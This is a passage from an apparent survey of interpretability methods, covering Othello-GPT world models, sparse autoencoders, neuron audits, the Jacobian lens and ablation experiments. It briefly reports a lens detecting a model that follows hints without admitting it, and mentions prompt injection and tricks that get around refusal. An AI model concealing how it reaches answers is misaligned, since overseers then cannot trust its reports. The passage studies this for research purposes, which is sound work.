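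*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues for the world model with an analogy. Someone who hears legal moves called out during a game, then finds two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the board, would naturally conclude that the caller is keeping track of the game. The interventions support a similar conclusion about the network. But the analogy makes the discovery look easier than it was, because a grid of seeds is visible to anyone and researchers missed the linear code until they tried the right labels.

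### Where the network uses the board

Nanda and colleagues could also intervene more simply with the new directions. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at every layer. Average errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the earlier method. Adding the "empty" direction in effect erased a disc, and errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

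They also found that the encoded board only partly explains the network's predictions. If the network always worked out the board before the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. But from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared first. Late in a game, most squares are full and a larger share of the empty ones are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough to predict them. Yet in 1,000 late positions, changing the encoded board still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors on average. The network seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

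Hazineh and colleagues tested which layers of the network use the board state to predict moves. They took two possible next moves, A and B, from the same position, then altered the activations after B so that a probe decoded the board that would follow A. If the network uses the board state at the altered layer, its predictions should change to those it makes after A. They did so mainly when the change was made in the middle layers and early in the game. Altering the last two layers had almost no effect, although probes were near their most accurate there.

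They also trained a network with a single layer and a single attention head. It made legal moves about 95 percent of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from its activations. But changing the encoded board did not change its predictions as expected. This may be partly because the only layer's activations go straight to the final output step, leaving no later layer to work out moves from the board. A network with four layers and one head did use its encoded board to predict moves.

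### A board built from local rules

A person following a game from a list of moves updates the board after each move. Othello-GPT has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves, so it cannot work through the moves one at a time. A 2024 research post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, described the network as instead applying many separate rules, each tied to a small part of the board.

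One neuron, for example, responds when someone has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it shifts the network's code for B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours". It does this whoever owned the discs on B4 and C4, so the shift is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. The rule also doesn't work for the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. Other neurons detect arrangements that make a particular move legal. Neurons in three of the later layers detected about three quarters of the 1,036 such arrangements with a score above 0.99, where 1 means no misses or false alarms.

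The evidence that these neurons affect the network's predictions is weaker than the evidence that they respond to the right arrangements. When the researchers switched off such neurons in the middle layers, the probability of the corresponding move fell by an average of only 1.5 percent, compared with a change of 0.03 percent for other squares. The effect was larger for the expected moves, as it should be, and it might be small overall because many rules contribute to each prediction. The researchers could not rule out that the network had also learned a compact general method. A commenter on the post thought that a large set of rules might be close to the best that a network of this design can do.

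The descriptions "bag of heuristics" and "world model" are compatible, because the definition given earlier requires only that a simple readout of the activations give the true board, regardless of how the layers produced it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses both descriptions. It looks for neurons that follow rules, and it describes the network as first updating a model of the board and then using it to predict moves. The rules do cast doubt on the stronger claim that the network has learned flipping as a general principle, since a rule that works only for A4, B4 and C4 is not a general concept of trapping a disc.

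*From States to Dynamics* (2026) studies how the Othello network's activations reveal rule violations. It uses linear probes and sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders look for directions in the activations without using labels.

### The same game in other networks

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, worried that the original evidence might be an effect of probing. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and compared the models' activations. For each pair of models, they looked for a linear map W that turns one model's activations F₁ into the other's, F₂, by minimizing ‖WF₁ − F₂‖. One version of the method used activations matched by game and move, and the other had to find the matches. The aligned activations were highly similar, and in some cases the version without matched examples reached 99 percent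 accuracy.

No one had to label a square as black or as mine, so the result does not depend on the choice of labels that made the first linear probes misleading. It does depend on the choice of layer, because the researchers compared the last one, where a model is about to produce its prediction. All seven models had learned to predict the next move of the same game, and with the full synthetic data they all made illegal moves less than 0.1 percent of the time. Their activations might therefore match because they encode similar predictions. The alignment shows that the models share a structure, but not that this structure represents the board.

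Yuan and Søgaard also asked the models for two moves in a row. Error rates, which were close to zero for a single move, rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent, even with all the synthetic data.

### Routes through Manhattan

A system can make nearly perfect predictions without having a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full. Telling two positions apart may require looking many moves ahead.

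They turned this idea into two tests, which they call compression and distinction. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether, when two sequences lead to different states, the network allows some continuations after one that it rejects after the other. Neither test requires a probe, although the researcher still has to say what counts as the same state.

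Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on routes through Manhattan and applied the tests to them. Each route gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes computed with street lengths varied to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. The researchers also forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with another legal one, then checked whether the rest of the route still followed real streets to the destination.

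| Training routes | Legal next turn | Linear probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A linear probe could usually read the current intersection from the first network's activations, and 97 percent of the routes this network produced were the shortest possible. Yet it treated different routes to the same place as if they led to different places, and almost all its routes failed when detours were forced at one turn in ten. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that best fitted the random-walk network's routes. Some of its streets ran in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers to cross other streets. A map drawn from true routes,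 with errors added at the network's error rate, was much closer to the real one, so random errors do not explain the result.

The compression test is strict. A pair of routes fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations contains a turn that the network accepts after the first route but gives a probability below 1 percent after the second. The random-walk network passed every time when the researchers checked only the next turn, but only half the time when they checked full continuations. The distinction scores have a different problem. A network trained on shortest routes should give legal but wasteful turns a low probability, yet the test counts this as a failure to learn the map. The detour results are more convincing, because a network that had learned the streets should be able to recover from a detour.

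The same tests gave very different results for Li and colleagues' two Othello networks. The synthetic version scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, and 97 percent of its games were entirely legal when random legal moves replaced one in ten of its own. The championship version scored 0.00 and 0.27, and only 5 percent of its games stayed legal under such replacements. Expert players avoid many legal moves, so the low probabilities it gave those moves could partly reflect strategy, but strategy does not explain the illegal moves it made after replacements. Its play was not reliably consistent with the board, even though the flexible probes could read much of the board from its best layer, with an error rate of 9.4 percent, far lower than for an untrained network.

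### Planets, and choosing the world model to test

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked what a trained network learns from a small amount of new data. Many patterns fit a few examples equally well, and a learner's tendency to prefer some of them is its inductive bias. A network that has learned Newton's mechanics should prefer patterns based on masses, positions and velocities.

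"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" describes a network with 109 million weights, trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples labeled by a simple function of the true physical state, and further trained a separate copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

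A second experiment tested for gravity directly. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further to predict the force, then had a program search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of simulated solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when a predictor had access to the true state, so the formula search was not at fault.

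Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how the network received its data. The original study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own "word", represented by a list of numbers that started out random. Neighboring positions therefore started out no more alike than distant ones, and the network had to learn the layout of space from the data. It learned this only roughly, and a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these lists with an R² of about 0.86. A network needs accurate positions to calculate distances and the forces that depend on them.

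Liu and colleagues instead gave networks the coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With a long history, they fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued it, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. With only the most recent positions, they represented forces, which makes sense because over short time steps Newton's laws give the next position from the current one and the one before.

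This reply accepts the failure in the original network and explains it. It also shows why a network could have a world model without representing forces. A network that fits ellipses models orbits systematically, but a researcher who tested only for forces would miss this, just as the linear probes for color missed the board.

Vafa and colleagues looked for such an alternative in Othello. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained networks further on a few labeled examples. They then checked whether the networks gave the same answer for move sequences that led to the same board and different answers for different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling boards apart. A transformer not trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had made the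 network more likely to treat different boards alike. The test depends only on whether two boards are the same, so it doesn't matter whether the researcher describes them by color or by owner.

The networks tended to merge boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained one to output the whole board, the boards it produced often had some discs wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves, so the errors make no difference to predicting the next move.

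The 2024 tests, both of which the synthetic Othello network passed, examined how a network plays the game it was trained for, while the 2025 test examined what a network uses to learn a new task. The results may therefore be compatible, though they seem to conflict. A network could compute the board in its middle layers, as the interventions indicate, and still learn a new task from the legal moves encoded nearer its output. The 2025 test also used a narrow set of positions, all from 210 ten-move openings that reach the same board through different move orders.

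Vafa and colleagues had to think of the idea about legal moves before they could test it. They acknowledge that their method requires someone to specify a world model in advance, and they call for methods that would construct one automatically from a network's behavior.

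## Features and concepts found without the analyst's labels

A probe can find only the concepts it has labels for, and in Othello-GPT, probes with the wrong labels missed almost the whole board. Researchers have therefore developed methods that decompose activations first and name the parts afterwards. The most widely used, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), is trained without labels, but its design relies on assumptions about how networks represent concepts.

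### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of numbers z₁, z₂, …, one for each item in a large dictionary, and makes most of them zero. The decoder gives each item a direction d₁, d₂, … in activation space and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

where b is the same for every input. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimize the average of

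‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activation. The second is a penalty for using the dictionary, and λ sets its size. Some newer designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active items directly.

This design rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can encode more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes little interference if only a few features are active at a time. Chris Potts of Stanford University explains in *Methodological disaster zone* that the SAE is meant to separate these directions so that each feature has its own dictionary entry.

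The method therefore assumes that features are directions. The circles that a small network used for modular addition don't fit along one direction, so an SAE would have to cover each circle with several items. Researchers usually also assume that each direction has one meaning a person could understand. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* treats this as a separate assumption. A network might use directions that mean nothing to us, or use meaningful features in a more complicated format.

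Sparsity can make a dictionary combine properties that the network stores separately. Suppose a network with two activations stores "red" along (1, 0) and "square" along (0, 1), and that a red square produces the activation (3, 3). A dictionary with one item for each property rebuilds this exactly, with values of z that add up to 3 + 3 = 6. A dictionary with a "red square" item along (0.71, 0.71) also rebuilds it exactly, but with a single value of about 4.24. The smaller total means a smaller sparsity penalty, so training will favor the combined item if red squares are common in the data and the dictionary has room.

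The researcher decides how many items the dictionary has. A common choice is 32 times the number of activations in a layer, which comes to 73,728 items for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

### Labels written by language models

Nobody can label that many items by hand, so researchers use language models to do it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues had a language model read up to 15 passages that strongly activated an item and write a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A second copy of the model then read the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the item, and predicted which ones did. The item's interpretability score is the share of passages the second copy classified correctly, so guessing would give about 0.5.

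The label is always in human words, because the model that writes it learned from human text. A high score shows that those words predict when the item is active, but the network may not use the item for anything, and another description might predict its activity equally well.

The label also depends on where the passages come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT. A neuron's sentences from one dataset often shared an obvious theme, but the theme was different in another dataset. A researcher using only one dataset would have confidently given the neuron a misleading name.

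### The same scores from random networks

Labels and scores that reflect what a network has learned should get worse when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. In many settings the random copies got similar interpretability scores. But scores fell to about chance level when the researchers gave each word fresh random numbers every time it appeared, so the scoring procedure does not produce high scores for everything.

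The difference between those two cases suggests an explanation. Words remain recognizable in the activations, as they do in the random copies of BERT, and because most words are rare, the text gives the activations a sparse structure. An SAE can recover this structure, and an item that responds to a single word is very easy to describe.

Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each item's activity was spread over different tokens. The measure is the sum of −p log₂p over all tokens, where p is a token's share of the item's activity. An item that responds to one token scores 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens scores 3. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers encode more abstract properties. In the random copies, it was lower and did not grow like this. The SAEs had found something different in the trained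 models that was not reflected in the average interpretability score.

Random networks do worse in some other comparisons. The gap in interpretability scores between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest Pythia models, and earlier researchers had found a clear gap in one-layer language models. SAEs also extract considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that less of this structure comes from the input, because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, don't necessarily occur as rarely as most words do.

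Researchers can also measure a property that is less likely to come from the text alone. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for sparsity in the computation between the input and output of one part of a network, meaning that each output item depends on few input items. Trained language models showed more of this sparsity than models with random weights. This result is better evidence of learned structure than a good label is, although the researchers still chose to look for sparsity.

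### Dictionaries that barely learn

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true directions they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding together about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs on these activations, giving each SAE 3,200 items and a target of 20 active at once. They counted a direction as recovered if one of the SAE's items pointed almost the same way.

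When some directions appeared far more often than others, as seems to happen in real networks, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, nearly all of them frequent. The fourth, TopK, which strictly limits the number of active items, recovered 43 percent. An SAE can rebuild activations this well while missing most of the true directions because, with the frequencies used here, the most common 8 percent of directions account for more than half of all appearances.

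This explanation fails in the simpler version of the experiment, where every direction was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the directions. The other three recovered almost none, but the dictionaries they found still described the data reasonably well, explaining about 67 percent of the variance. On a real network, where nobody knows the true directions, a researcher could not have told these dictionaries from a correct one by the rebuilding error alone.

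The researchers compared SAEs with versions whose training was restricted, using real activations, mostly from Gemma-2-2B. One version kept the dictionary's directions fixed at random values. A second let the directions move only slightly, and a third fixed the encoder's weights, which determine which contexts activate each dictionary item.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random baseline |
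|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from few items | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The test in the last row checks whether changing an item's value changes only the intended fact. For example, after a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still outputs French as the language spoken there.

These figures are less damning than they look, because the baseline that does best overall is only partly random. Each direction in this version had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so training could turn it by up to 37 degrees. A direction at that limit is 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a direction that training chose. Two random directions in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions typically have a similarity of around 0.02, so a similarity of 0.6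 with a real feature would show a lot of learning. Training could also change the encoder.

The versions with completely fixed directions are a fairer test of what training adds. They explained 58 percent of the variance, against 85 percent for the full SAE, and scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing, against 0.72 to 0.74. For predicting a concept from the single best item, though, fixed random directions did as well as trained ones, at 0.70. With tens of thousands of items to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues use these results to criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs, but do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing.

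### Other dictionaries for the same network

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose kept the network and data the same and changed only the SAE's random starting values. SAEs with 131,000 items, trained on part of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, shared about 30 percent of their features between runs.

Leask and colleagues varied the dictionary's size in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). Some items in a larger dictionary carried information that a smaller one had missed, while others were finer versions of items the smaller one already had. They then trained a second SAE on the directions of the first to see whether the items could be broken down further. An item for Einstein split into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A larger dictionary therefore gives more specific concepts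 but not indivisible ones, as the example of the red square would lead us to expect.

The items in a dictionary can still describe something real in the network, just as "Einstein" and "a famous German scientist" can both accurately describe the same person. But a researcher cannot take the number of items as the number of concepts in the network, or treat an item as one of the network's basic units just because one dictionary contains it.

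There is also evidence that SAEs find similar structure in different networks. Lan and colleagues (2024) matched features from SAEs trained on different language models by which tokens activated them, then compared how the matched features were arranged relative to one another. The arrangements were more similar than expected by chance. Some of this similarity could come from the text, since even networks with random weights preserve some of its structure.

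### Back to the neurons

Some researchers now argue that SAEs were unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire contends that most neurons have a meaning people can understand and that researchers can study them directly. "Neuron" has a narrower sense here than before and means a unit inside an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position in the text separately.

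Such neurons deserve special attention because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Rotating the axes defined by the neurons would change what the network computes, so these axes are part of the network rather than the analyst's choice. The residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, has no such natural axes. Heap, Korznikov and their colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linsefors expects networks to compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in the neurons. If so, SAEs could be useful for the residual stream but unnecessary for the neurons.

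The most famous neuron that seemed to mix unrelated things is in InceptionV1, an early image model. It responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks that it detects a V shape found in both. If this is right, the neuron always had one meaning, and it looked like a mixture because researchers described pictures by the objects in them.

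Cammarata gives similar examples from language models. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. The neuron's training history explains this combination, which might seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the final neuron. An automated tool reported that another neuron, for the Titanic, had unrelated functions. In many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier words.

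In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main job. Another 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and different models may explain much of the change, but so may the standard for counting a neuron as interpretable. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one views as "one thing", for example whether similar idioms in two languages are one concept or two.

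A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea in ways that depend less on this judgment. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its many blocks of neurons, called experts, for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in these experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. AI agents also experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Another model could use a description to tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but this test was easy because it compared passages with random text, which rarely touches on a neuron's subject. More impressively, models used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. When the researchers switched off a neuron,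 replacing its strong activations with values predicted from the description undid 73 percent of the damage that could be undone.

The finding about weak activations may not carry over to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in error to the same 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, still well above the 7.8 percent that Tigges and colleagues had kept. But the number of neurons rose with model size, and the largest model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Someone trying to understand a single prediction has to account for all of these neurons, so the larger models are harder to interpret in this respect.

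Others doubt that understanding individual neurons would be enough to understand a network. Potts told MIT Technology Review that Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' inner workings that anyone understands at under 0.01 percent. Knowing what each neuron responds to is much less than knowing how the neurons work together. But the case of the V shape shows why it would be premature to call a neuron meaningless just because no one has yet thought of the right description.

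### Words from the model's own vocabulary

Another family of methods takes its labels from the model. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token a language model can output, the lens finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that token, immediately or later.

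A small change to an activation h at layer ℓ and position t leads to changes in the last layer's activations at that position and all later ones. The Jacobian is the table of rates at which this happens. The researchers averaged it over positions and over a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ at or after t

To read a new activation h, the method multiplies it by J_ℓ and applies the model's usual output step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. J_ℓ is averaged across texts because an activation can lead to a word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text. An older method, the logit lens, applies the output step directly to h, as if all layers used the same coordinates.

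The readouts can contain words that appear in neither the input nor the output. In one experiment, the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", although nobody had trained a probe for these numbers.

The directions also affect what the model says. When asked to think of a sport and name it, the model had "Soccer" in its readout just before it answered. When the researchers swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, it answered "Rugby". They also split the average activation for a concept into a part made from 16 lens directions, which held only 6 to 7 percent of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the first part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials,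 compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

We should expect some difference of this kind, because the researchers chose the lens directions for their effect on words. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, found other evidence more compelling in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), which Anthropic had requested. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model can first work out "France" and then "Paris". In the middle layers, swapping the lens direction for the country changed the answer more effectively than swapping the direction for the city. This is much easier to explain if the lens has found an intermediate step than if it only pushes the model toward saying certain words.

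### What the vocabulary leaves out

The J-lens replaces the researcher's list of concepts with the model's list of tokens. But the tokens come from human writing, and the lens can identify only concepts that a single token expresses. "Prompt injection", a way of hijacking a model with hidden instructions, shows up as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", which a reader has to combine. Concepts with no short name may not show up at all.

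Nanda and two students tried to reproduce the results by applying the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens. A single Chinese token can express what would take several English ones, and four tokens with meanings such as "what does it mean" and "this sentence" kept appearing in the readout after ambiguous lines. For example, they appeared at the unexpected line break after a line about a drummer boy, shortly before "song" or "poem". When the researchers subtracted the directions for these tokens, the model got worse at identifying the kind of text. These results are preliminary, and the subtraction may simply have disrupted the model. Nanda suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies encode something similar, but the lens has no single token to show it.

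The J-lens can also make a layer look emptier than it is. In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Anthropic's researchers could not tell whether those layers lack concepts the model could put into words or encode them in a form the lens cannot read. *R-lens* (2026) describes a small change to the Jacobian calculation that gives clearer readouts in early layers and detects relevant concepts the J-lens misses, so at least some of the apparent emptiness was an artifact of the method. The J-lens also does not always improve on its predecessor, the logit lens, which did better in *J-Lens* (2026), a small test on the older model GPT-2.

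Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a further refinement called the J++ lens. It divides the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard clusters that give poor readouts. A final step filters out readout tokens judged to be spurious. The new lens more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning in tests where researchers know what to look for. Outside such tests, the filter risks removing a strange word that looks like noise but is the first sign of a concept nobody expected, like the Chinese tokens in Qwen. Anthropic's researchers say they see some readouts they cannot interpret and do not know whether these are noise or content they fail to recognize.

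Nanda expects the lens to miss concepts and produce false positives, and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. A commenter on the review tested a similar use on a model that had learned to follow hints without admitting it. On new data, the lens scored 0.746 at detecting this behavior, compared with 0.690 for a classifier that used only the words in the text. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. A single test on one model is weak evidence about the lens in general, but readouts need a text-only baseline as much as probes do.

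### Asking the model about an injected concept

If models could report their own internal states, researchers would not have to choose the labels. Concept injection tests this ability. A researcher adds a concept's direction to a model's activations, then asks the model whether it notices an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The researcher can check the answer because they know which concept they added.

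Anthropic's researchers ran a version of this experiment with directions from the J-lens. They injected a concept while the model was reading the user's message, and in most trials the model later reported the right concept. Injecting "lightning" did not make the model say "lightning" earlier in its answer, which suggests the injection didn't just make the word more likely everywhere.

In other models, noticing an injection and naming the injected concept are separate abilities. Large open models can often detect that something has been injected but name the wrong concept, most commonly "apple". Such a guess probably reflects what a model tends to say when it has to name something, so a fluent report may contain no information about the injected concept.

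Even a correct "yes" is ambiguous, because a strong injection may disturb the model enough to make "yes" a more likely answer to any question. *Introspection or entropy* tests this in open models by asking unrelated factual questions during the injection. It argues that a report counts as introspection only if the model draws on its internal state directly and represents that state as its own. Someone who learns that they are angry only by seeing their face in a mirror, for example, has not introspected. It concludes that current open models meet neither condition. But in an open model with 32 billion weights, injection shifted answers to unrelated questions less than answers to the question about injected thoughts, so a general tendency to say "yes" does not fully explain the shift.

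Even if the model's reports were perfect, the experiment would provide only limited evidence about whether the findings depend on the researcher's concepts. The researcher picks a concept from a list of words such as "bread" or "justice" and constructs the direction from it. Success therefore shows that the model can name a concept the researcher put into it, but not that it could describe a concept of its own for which people have no word.

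### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess allows a more direct test of whether researchers can find concepts they did not already have. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that strong players lacked.

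The researchers looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero without starting from a list of known ideas, such as pins or king safety. They compared the continuations that AlphaZero preferred with ones it had considered and rejected, and looked for sparse directions in its activations that separated the two. They kept only the directions that passed two tests. To test whether a concept could be learned from examples, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. To test whether the concept was new, they checked whether activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the direction more easily than activations from human games could.

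Four top grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. They learned from positions and moves, so no one had to put the concepts into words. This avoids the weakness of automatic labels, which can describe a concept only in terms the labelling model already has.

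The researchers still assumed that a concept is a sparse direction, and their test of novelty depends on which human games they used for comparison. But these choices did not specify which moves a concept would favor, and it is hard to see how the choices could have made strong players better at finding moves in unfamiliar positions. It is less certain that a player improved because of a particular direction. The study had only four players, and some of their gain could have come from a more general lesson, such as taking seriously the kind of move that AlphaZero tends to play and grandmasters usually dismiss.

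## Interventions on activations and the illusions they produce

A probe's accuracy and a feature's label are both evidence of correlation. A network can encode a property it never uses, as some of Ravichander and colleagues' networks did with verb tense. Researchers test for causation by intervening, which means changing some activations while the network runs and watching the output. If nothing else differs between two runs, the change in activations must have caused any change in the output. The Othello researchers used this reasoning when they altered an encoded disc and the predicted moves changed to match. It can still be unclear how to describe what caused the effect, and whether the network relies on it when nobody intervenes.

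Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their example is refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request.

| Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Association: do activations at this layer predict refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | Whether the layer represents or computes refusal |
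| Intervention: does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the model's refusal mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new tricks that get around refusal |
| Counterfactual: on a prompt where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused refusal on this prompt | Whether it would work on other prompts |

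Activations can predict refusal without causing it, for example if an earlier layer encodes something else that affects both the activations and the decision to refuse. Intervening on the activations rules out that explanation. Researchers often go on to claim that they have found the one place responsible for a behavior, but an effect on the output cannot establish that.

### Removing a property

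The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zeros or with its output on unrelated prompts. This is too crude for testing a single concept, because one component can carry many kinds of information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed one property at a time. They trained a linear probe to predict the property, then deleted the part of each activation along the directions the probe used. They repeated this with new probes trained on what remained, until no linear probe did much better than always guessing the most common label. They then ran the rest of the model on the altered activations and measured how well it predicted words.

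They applied this to the last layer of BERT, which has 768 activations. BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly before the change. Since any deletion might do damage, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Words correct after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 |
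| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Deleting part of speech did far more damage than deleting random directions. A probe could also detect where phrases start, yet deleting this information did no harm. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much the model depended on a property.

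The 87-point drop for grammatical relations is weaker evidence than it appears, because deleting 738 of 768 directions at random does nearly as much damage. In another control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model back the correct labels and retrained its output step. Accuracy recovered fully or almost fully for the other properties but reached only 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so the deletion for that property had also removed other information.

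The finding about phrases applies only to this layer and this task. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When the researchers hid the word that the model had to predict, deleting the directions that encode the ends of phrases lowered performance by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for deleting random directions.

### Copying activations from another input

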